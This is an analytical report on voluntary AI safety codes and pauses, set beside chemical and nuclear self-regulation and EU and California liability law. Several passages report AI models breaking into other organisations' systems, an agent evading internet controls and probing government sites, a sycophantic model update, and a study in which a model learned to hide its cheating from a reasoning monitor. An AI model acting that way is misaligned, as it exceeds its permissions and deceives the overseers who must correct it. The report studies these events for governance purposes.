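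In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all 16 companies that had made the commitments. They broke the commitments into specific criteria and checked each company's public disclosures against them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

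Scoring companies on public evidence lets others check the results, but the scores partly measure openness. A company with excellent security might describe little of it, so a zero does not prove that its weights were easy to steal. A company can also earn points for a well-written policy that its staff ignore. None of the eight commitments dealt with what a company should reward in training, so OpenAI could rank first and still release the sycophantic update of April 2025. The study also does not show whether the companies would have done the same things without promising to. By August 2025, Anthropic (2025) was reporting considerable overlap between the several voluntary frameworks it had joined, which suggests that signing another may not require a company to change much.

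President Trump reached an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The accord has one advantage over the 2023 commitments, because outsiders can check more easily whether a company has hired an auditor than whether it has tested its models thoroughly. But an auditor has to judge a company against some standard, and a good result may mean little if the company wrote that standard itself. Gallagher would rather have an independent body write the standard, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American companies' accounts. Two months after the signing, Dario Amodei was calling for compulsory testing by government agencies or outside organisations,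 according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### How far the codes cover training rewards

These codes mostly regulate what a model can do and who can access it, and rarely address what a developer rewards. Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses a reward signal, mainly in a rule about keeping records. For level 3 models, the company had to keep logs of what a model produced in training for at least 30 days and watch for unexpected attempts to act in the real world. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, so it did not apply to flattery.

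The 2026 policy comes a little closer, because Anthropic plans to centralise its records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for training processes or data that conflict with its constitution. The constitution, a public document on how its Claude models should behave, discourages flattery, so the search might find a reward signal that encouraged it. This would catch the problem earlier than testing the finished model. The search is still only a plan, listed among the company's measures for the most dangerous threshold, and no outsider has shown that it works.

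In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and left it to other policies, such as its Model Spec, which had no test behind it that could block a launch. Nine days later, the company began releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The old category might not have caught the update's sycophancy, since persuasion and flattery are different.

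OpenAI does state one rule that directly concerns rewards. The automated graders it uses in reinforcement learning do not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's researchers showed the risk of basing rewards on this reasoning in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model on coding tasks and used a second model to look for cheating. The second model caught far more of it when it could read the reasoning, which often revealed an intention to cheat. But when the researchers also lowered the reward for suspicious reasoning, the trained model eventually learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention.

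OpenAI's rule keeps graders away from a model's reasoning. The company gives up an easy way to make a model look better behaved, but it keeps a useful source of warnings. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on what the agents had written. However, the rule does not restrict which results earn a reward, so a developer could follow it and still reward thumbs-up clicks. Outsiders also have to take OpenAI's word that it follows the rule.

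In the summer of 2026, Anthropic went further and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August 31 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks and earns a score, so pausing one suspends the incentives it creates. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. Anthropic itself decided which environments counted as higher-risk and when to resume using them.

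### The pauses of 2026

In the months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI repeatedly stopped valuable work, though no law or court order required it to. This is the best evidence that developers sometimes restrain themselves.

| Date in 2026 | Incident or outside pressure | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| July 21–30 | OpenAI and then Anthropic disclose break-ins by their models | |
| August 7 | | OpenAI pauses internal work on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, that does not meet stronger controls |
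| August 18 | | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| August 31 | | Anthropic reports its pause of higher-risk environments |
| Early September | A senator opens an inquiry into OpenAI | |
| Mid-September | | Anthropic and OpenAI pledge to admit embedded evaluators |
| September 20–25 | An OpenAI agent evades internet controls in training; OpenAI discloses that agents probed US government sites | OpenAI pauses other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools |
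| September 28 | | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| September 29–30 | A safety group sues OpenAI over the attack; an official confirms the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| November 12–16 | Four non-profits sue five developers; California sues OpenAI | |
| November 30 | | Anthropic announces a pause in releases and delays training |

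All of OpenAI's pauses came before anyone sued it over the attack, so no such lawsuit can have caused them, but fear of one might have. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating, and the company's lawyers must have expected claims. A lawyer worried about negligence would also advise stopping a system once it was found to be dangerous. The engineers had their own good reason to stop, since they could not rely on their containment. Legal and practical motives would have led to the same decision, so we cannot tell from the dates which was responsible.

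Press reports disagree on what prompted the September pause. The Press Trust of India connected it to the agent that evaded internet controls on September 20, while the Associated Press connected it to the earlier probing of government sites. The pause was broad, which suggests that OpenAI was worried about more than one faulty run. But OpenAI's pauses came only after its own agents had done something alarming, so they are better evidence that the company responds to failures than that its voluntary code prevents them.

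The August 7 decision has the clearest link to a written policy. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model even during development. The framework therefore probably influenced the decision, although the Hugging Face attack three weeks earlier would have been reason enough for stronger controls. The restraint was brief. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, formally classified Astra as critical on September 1 and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later, with its most dangerous cyber abilities restricted.

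OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned is stronger evidence of restraint. The company had intended to release the model in October but found in internal tests that it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it had permission to do. If the report is accurate, OpenAI gave up a planned product before it had hurt any customer, which it did not do in 2025 when its testers were uneasy about GPT-4o. But by then OpenAI was also facing a Senate inquiry, a federal investigation and much bad press, and another embarrassing release could have hurt it more than a delay. It is also unclear how much revenue the company gave up, because the original Astra stayed on sale. In his commentary on Anthropic's share listing, Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to version 6.2.

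On September 12, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside a company. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. If the evaluators can publish what they find, this could correct an important weakness of the earlier codes, under which companies judged their own compliance. But both companies were under scrutiny when they made the pledges, and admitting a few testers is a much smaller concession than slowing down. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's listing documents that it would accept evaluators unilaterally but would slow development only if the whole industry did.

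Anthropic nevertheless acted alone at the end of November. Scripps News reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others. It also reports that Anthropic would extend the six-week delay if it was not satisfied with its progress.

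Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. But the non-profits' suit for a freeze on development was 18 days old, and a company facing such a suit benefits from showing that it can restrain itself. Anthropic's policy did not require the pause. Since April 2026 it has said only that the company is free to pause when it sees fit. Anthropic slowed down nine months after withdrawing its general promise to do so, which makes it doubtful that the written promise ever mattered most.

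Recruitment may be part of the explanation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a voluntary code carries a real sanction, because a developer that abandons it may lose staff. This fits the evidence from OSHA's press releases. Mowshowitz replies that even the best practices in the industry are inadequate, and that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race.

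Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the November pause, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The shares had been trading for only 11 days, so the rise could have had other causes. But if investors did welcome the delay, a pause may cost a developer less than its executives fear.

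## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

AI developers' oldest code dates from 2023, so nobody knows how well they will keep such promises over decades. American chemical companies and nuclear plant operators have policed themselves since the 1980s, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most people did not distinguish between companies. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Canadian companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the programme in October 1989 and made participation a condition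 of membership.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes six chemical industry codes containing more than 100 practices. The codes required companies to set up procedures but let them choose their own targets. Under the pollution code, for example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could do so by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. A board member of the industry association called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

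### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the toxic chemicals that American factories emit. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry.

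A plant can cut its pollution and still fall further behind similar plants. For example, if its emissions fall from 130 units to 110 while those of similar plants fall from 100 to 70, it has cut its pollution by about 15%, but its excess over the others has grown from 30 units to 40.

Responsible Care's members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and its progress sped up after 1990, but the members only kept to their earlier pace. An executive who looked only at the members' falling emissions could easily have thought the programme was working.

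However, companies chose whether to join the association, and those that expected trouble cutting pollution may have been keener to join. King and Lenox therefore ran a second analysis that controlled for permanent differences between firms. The members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left during those years, so this test relied on little data. They concluded that the programme had probably not helped and were cautious about saying that it had done harm.

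Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the problem more directly, using data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms. They looked for pressures that would push a company to join without affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local regulators make Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership costs the whole company less, and its Louisiana plant joins too, though nothing has changed there. For firms with a single plant, they used other predictors, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

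They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of cuts. The method assumes that events in New Jersey affect pollution in Louisiana only through membership. If Dow used its new equipment at both plants, members would look cleaner than the programme had made them, and the true increase would be larger. But if Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana, the study would wrongly attribute the extra pollution to the programme. The exact figure is uncertain, because the earlier version, with fewer plants, found no average change in pollution per employee and increases of 7–9% in only some calculations. Neither version found that members polluted less on average.

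Members did better on accidents, however, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), which studied 2,963 plants over the same years. One likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas steady emissions cost it little. Their paper *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* puts losses from accidents in the American chemical industry at $3bn to $5bn a year. Companies that already want to prevent something can use a shared code to learn how. By the same reasoning, a voluntary AI code might do more to stop thefts of a developer's own models than to stop flattery that its users enjoy.

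### Outside certification

A defender of Responsible Care told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association was replacing its codes with a standard management system and had added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member had to have an independent auditor certify it. Andrew King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Michael Lenox had directly helped to improve the programme. If so, measurement by outsiders improved the programme in a way that the members' own grades had not.

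The pollution studies end in 1996 and 2001, so they show that the programme failed without outside checks but not whether the later checks fixed it. Testing that requires comparing members with non-members before and after 2005, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* does for accidents at 1,460 facilities. This design separates the effect of certification from that of membership, but may not separate it from the effect of the new security programme. An auditor who certifies a management system also mainly confirms that a company has procedures, not that it pollutes less.

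### How nuclear plants inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit, to raise standards at its plants. Three decades later, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. By then, 26 utilities ran 104 nuclear reactors at 66 sites.

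INPO inspected every site every two years. A team of about 20 studied the site's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks at the plant, watching staff handle simulated emergencies and examining maintenance, training and engineering. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for up to two years. The rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

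INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade, which the public did not see. An executive whose site had scored 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1.

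Low grades also cost money. The utilities insured their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charged less for sites with better grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to prove that its oversight was as good, and would probably have lost its cover. None had tried. Utilities also had a stake in each other's safety under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own insurance covers. Devanney, a fierce critic of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes that this made the plants each other's insurers.

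The NRC can close a plant, and INPO alerts it to serious problems. That mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where peer pressure alone failed for more than two years. INPO's inspectors began reporting pervasive problems there in December 1984, including employees asleep at work. The NRC ordered the plant to shut in 1987, and INPO helped force out the utility's leaders the following year. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" (quoted in King and Lenox).

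### What the safety record can show

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995, according to industry figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). Significant events, such as damage to important safety equipment, fell from an average of 0.44 per plant in 1990 to 0.03 in 2000. The NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

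Nobody can say how much of this improvement came from INPO, because every utility with a reactor joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), an industry report, credits INPO, the utilities, the NRC and a change in the NRC's approach to risk. Ownership may have mattered too. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety improved at reactors after regulated utilities sold them to companies that competed to sell power.

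The indicators can also miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor. In the NRC's *External Stakeholder Survey Results*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, wrote that the NRC's indicators had been "blissfully ignorant" of the failures behind the damage. The group also accused plant owners of lobbying to change the thresholds whenever their scores looked bad.

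### Which companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, compared companies within a single legal system, which avoids some of the difficulty of comparing industries. They followed American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and examined which of those that had promised to police themselves later improved their compliance.

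Facilities were more likely to keep their promise to self-regulate if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or already had a poor record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

Short and Toffel found that surveillance helped companies keep their promises and threats did not. A company that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away, while regular inspections make it harder to forget a promise freely made. But regulators also tend to threaten the companies they trust least, which might have broken their promises anyway. Anthropic made its 2023 promise to pause without an explicit threat, but no regulator was checking whether it complied. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026 amid lawsuits and a federal inquiry.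 Short and Toffel's findings give some reason to doubt both commitments.

### Four conditions applied to AI developers

King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". The contrast between the two industries suggests that it also depends on whether one company's accident would hurt the whole industry and whether others can measure the outcomes.

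| Condition | Responsible Care before certification | US nuclear power | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the rest | Through reputation | Through reputation, regulation and shared liability | Increasingly, through investigations and lawsuits |
| Outsiders inspect | No | Yes, INPO and the NRC | Some have promised it |
| Credible sanction | Expulsion, never used | Dearer insurance or closure | Lawsuits, but no licence to lose |
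| Measurable outcomes | Emissions | Shutdowns, safety failures and radiation doses | Some behaviour, but not training rewards |

Two industries are too few to show which condition matters most, and they differed in other ways. The chemical industry had excellent emissions data and its self-regulation still failed, so measurement alone is not enough.

AI developers already bear some of the consequences of one another's accidents. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems, non-profits sued Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business as well. But American utilities mostly had local monopolies when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so they could help a struggling plant without losing customers to it. A chatbot company can gain users from a rival's scandal, and no law makes it pay for the rival's accident.

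Shared exposure can also encourage a weak code. In an experiment described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), researchers asked people whether they supported strict environmental laws, told them about companies' voluntary measures, and asked again. The answers depended more on how many companies took part than on how much those companies promised. An industry that mainly wants to avoid legislation therefore has reason to recruit every company to a weak code.

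Inspection is changing fastest, since Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit embedded evaluators. AI developers would find it hard to copy INPO's use of borrowed staff, because a Google engineer inspecting OpenAI's training would see valuable secrets. Hiring independent experts at industry rates would also be expensive, because AI developers award their staff valuable shares.

A sanction is harder to arrange for AI developers. American competition law limits how far rivals can jointly punish a competitor, no regulator licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, and insurers have been reluctant to cover AI risks at all. Courts and state attorneys general could fill part of the gap if they act. The oil spill commission describes a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman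 ended it in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed" after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market.

AI developers' products may be easier for outsiders to test than chemical or nuclear plants. Anyone can ask a public chatbot the same thousand questions before and after an update and count how often it flatters, whereas an outsider cannot enter a chemical plant to test its valves without the company's permission. The testers would have to keep changing their questions so that developers could not train their models on them. They also cannot see the reward signal or test a model that the company uses only internally. OpenAI, for example, had kept one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face for internal use.

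## Codes tied to legal consequences in the EU and the United States

American nuclear operators followed their own standards partly because a regulator could close their plants and their insurer could charge them more. Lawmakers have begun to attach legal consequences to AI codes too. A developer can choose whether to follow such a code, but the choice may later affect a fine or a damages suit.

### What signing the EU's Code gives a developer

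The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A month earlier, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that independent experts had drafted. It has chapters on documentation, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only the most capable models.

About two dozen companies signed the Code at the start, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, but it must still obey the Act.

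A developer can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until official European standards appear. Following one of those standards would create a legal presumption that the developer had met the duties it covers. Adherence to the Code creates no such presumption and, according to the Code's own text, is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission has said that it will mainly check whether signatories keep to the Code, while other developers must explain their own methods and can expect more requests for information. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

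The safety chapter requires a developer to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model, and hold back the release if the risk exceeds that level. The developer must always consider the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A chatbot that flatters one user at a time fits the Code's definition of manipulation poorly, because the definition concerns large populations or powerful decision-makers. The Code covers reward hacking better, since developers must also consider whether a model tends to depart from what people intended.

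Before release, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on how it trained the model and how it intends the model to behave. The Act also requires a record of what the developer optimised for. Officials could compare the two and might find a conflict like the one between OpenAI's Model Spec and its thumbs-up signal, but the Code doesn't require anyone to make the comparison.

### Fines, recalls and European damages suits

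The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. Models released before August 2025 have another year to comply. Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, so the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act.

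No fine or recall appears to have become public in the first four months, but that is too short a time to judge these powers. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission fined X €120m two years after opening a case against it.

The AI Act gives victims no right to damages, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. But a revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software put on the market after December 9, 2026, once countries have written it into national law. Courts must presume a product was defective if the victim shows it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act might trigger this presumption, but a breach of the voluntary Code probably would not, although it could help prove a breach of the Act.

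### California's voluntary audits

California considered giving developers much more legal protection in return for an outside check. Under the original bill, certification of an AI model by a private organisation would have shielded its developer from most injury suits (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). Legislators weakened that protection twice.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a suit over injury or property damage |
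|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certificate defeats the claim unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, but the victim can rebut this |
| Signed in September 2026 | The court can consider an audit, but presumes nothing from it |

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) contains the May version. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which provides that an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm from AI. Failing to follow a standard does not by itself make a developer liable, and no developer has to hire an auditor.

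Under this wording, whether a developer was audited is relevant, whatever the audit found. A developer could tell a jury that it had invited outside scrutiny, and the victim's lawyers could then ask what the auditors had found. The law allows companies to skip the audit, and a company that expects bad findings may prefer to do so.

SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. California's Government Operations Agency then has a year to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. These auditors may charge developers market rates, but their fees cannot depend on the result. A developer that dislikes its auditor's findings can still hire a different auditor the next year.

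A companion law, AB 1405, requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must have no interest that would impair their independence, and the agency can remove those who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so a lenient auditor can still hope for a job afterwards.

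The registry may be little used at first. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) noted that California had not yet enacted a law requiring an independent AI audit, despite several attempts.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026. By July Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The bill requires developers of large models with more than $500m in annual revenue to publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it. An outside auditor must check their compliance every year, explain any material deviation and assess their internal controls. State officials can read the full report, and the public gets a summary. As under the White House accord, the auditor may be checking a company against undemanding promises that the company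 wrote itself. The plan also need not address flattery, because it is for catastrophic risks.

### A company's own code as evidence

Even without a special statute, a published code can help or hurt a developer in court. American courts have long treated an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof of it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry did without them. A developer that followed every common AI safety practice could also lose if the whole industry had neglected an obvious test.

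A company's internal rules can be used as evidence against it when it breaks them. California's Supreme Court held in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) that a jury may consider an employer's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required. People injured after OpenAI's April 2025 update could therefore cite the company's Model Spec as evidence that it should have tested for sycophancy.

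Published codes are also promises to the public. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a campaigner sue Nike for false advertising over its statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Today he would also have to show a loss of his own, as must the safety group suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 also specifically bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their safety frameworks.

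How enforceable a company's promise is depends heavily on its wording. In 2017 a US federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled shareholders by publishing an ethics code that its chief executive then broke, because the court considered such codes aspirational. A promise to test every model for flattery before release would be much easier to enforce than a promise to take flattery seriously. Lawyers who know this will advise developers to publish the vaguer promise, which is less useful to everyone else. A law that requires specific commitments, or an auditor who refuses to approve vague ones, can partly correct this.

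### Protection from suits over customers' misuse

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a stronger incentive to accept outside rules. A government commission would license several private bodies, which would write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Certified developers could not be sued in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models. They would lose this protection if they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

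| Case | Likely effect of Ball's safe harbour |
|---|---|
| A developer's agents break into another company during a test | None, because the developer was running the model itself |
| A gunman uses a chatbot to plan an attack | Blocks the victims' suit, unless an exception applies |
| A suicidal teenager confides in a chatbot | Depends on whether the court calls this misuse |
| A chatbot flatters a patient into refusing treatment | Probably none, because the patient used it normally |
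| A state sues over misleading safety claims under a consumer protection statute | None, because the protection covers only tort claims |

OpenAI already argues that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. Under Ball's scheme, that argument could defeat a claim outright instead of reducing the company's share of the blame, so both sides would fight hard over what counts as misuse.

Ball objects to ordinary liability partly because juries award very different sums for similar harms. He also cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money paid out in tort litigation, compared with 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. He compares AI to the telephone network and the power grid, whose owners do not pay when a customer uses them to commit fraud. The comparison works for someone who drafts a fraudulent email with a chatbot, but less well when the model's output encourages the harm,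 because a telephone company does not compose what callers hear. Ball acknowledges that many of these protected industries are heavily regulated, whereas his own rules would be optional.

### Whether a safe harbour buys real precaution

Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, though he says the views are his own. Fathom sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier under the bill. The Senate committee's analysts feared that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards, and that a certified developer would have little reason to look for new dangers.

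The hypothetical company described earlier shows how both sides could be right. Its planned reward change would cause an expected $80m in harm, but few victims would win their claims, so the company expects to pay only $20m. Suppose it can now seek a certificate.

| Option | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Expected damages | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | $0 | $80m | $20m | $20m |
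| Rigorous certificate | $15m | $40m | $0 | $15m |
| Very demanding certificate | $30m | $10m | $0 | $30m |
| Lenient certificate | $2m | $80m | $0 | $2m |
| Rigorous certificate, but victims can still win 15% of cases | $15m | $40m | $6m | $21m |

Without a safe harbour, the rigorous precautions would save the company $10m by halving its expected damages, but they would cost $15m, so it would not take them. The safe harbour makes them worthwhile for the company, and expected harm falls by $40m. But if a lenient certifier is available, the company will choose it. The company then saves $18m, the public is no safer, and victims lose their compensation.

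The safe harbour also cannot secure precautions that cost more than the liability it removes, including legal fees and uncertainty. The company would therefore refuse the very demanding certificate, even though it would be best for society. Sycophancy is a poor candidate for this bargain because few of its victims are likely to sue, so the developer has little liability to trade away.

To deter lenient certification, Ball proposes letting the government revoke a certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had approved. Developers would then have a reason to avoid careless certifiers. But if most of the industry used the same certifier, revoking its licence would remove protection from all those developers at once, including those that had done nothing wrong. Officials might hesitate to do that, as prosecutors hesitate to charge large companies.

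Ball also suggests milder versions, in which the protection could stop at $500m in property damage or a certificate could create only a presumption of reasonable care. He accepts that some developers might not join on those terms, as in the last row of the table. California's final law leaves victims' rights almost intact and so gives developers little reason to take part.

There is little evidence from other fields that safe harbours change behaviour. In the 1990s, Maine let doctors in some specialties use compliance with official guidelines as a defence, and barred patients from citing the same guidelines against them. The state's insurance regulator later found no measurable effect on malpractice claims or premiums. Doctors already had professional reasons to follow guidelines, so developers might respond differently. For lawmakers who want to offer developers some legal protection, a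 rebuttable presumption is still safer than a safe harbour because it limits the damage if the certifier is lenient.

### Why a minimum standard can strengthen liability

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) shows that a compulsory minimum standard of care can correct a weakness of negligence law. In its model, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than a court requires, but it must choose how much care to take before it knows what the court will require. It may therefore take too little care in the hope of a lenient court. The compulsory minimum works best if regulators set it lower than they would without liability, because the threat of a suit also encourages care.

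In a hypothetical example, a developer chooses between no testing, basic testing and full testing for sycophancy. A court is equally likely to require any of the three.

| | No testing | Basic testing | Full testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | $0 | $2m | $7m |
| Expected harm | $20m | $12m | $6m |
| Company's expected cost under negligence alone | $13.3m | $6m | $7m |
| With basic testing compulsory | Not allowed | $8m | $7m |
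| With a safe harbour for basic testing | $13.3m | $2m | $7m |

Under negligence alone, the developer chooses basic testing. It is liable only if the court requires full testing, so its expected damages are a third of $12m. Full testing would be better for society because testing and harm would together cost $13m instead of $14m.

If the law makes basic testing compulsory, no court will accept less. The two stricter outcomes become equally likely and basic testing now costs the developer $8m, so the developer switches to full testing. The rule raises the developer's level of care even though it requires only what the developer was already doing. The safe harbour has the opposite effect. It removes the strictest outcome instead of the most lenient one, so the developer has no reason to go beyond basic testing.

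SB 813 does neither. A voluntary standard could still act as a minimum if courts came to expect every developer to meet it, but the law specifically bars them from holding a developer liable solely for failing to do so.

### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

A minimum safety requirement can also backfire if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and an application maker that adapts it, as when a small firm turns a chatbot into a medical assistant. The two companies invest in turn and share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety and performance. Penalties are severe enough that both always obey the law.

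Suppose that only safety matters, each point of safety brings in $4m, and the companies split the revenue equally. A company's cost in millions of dollars is the square of the number of points it adds, so one point costs $1m and two cost $4m.

| Rule | Developer adds | Application maker adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | $3m | $3m |
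| Application maker must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | $3.6m | $0.36m |
| Developer must reach 1.2 and application maker 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | $3.36m | $3.36m |

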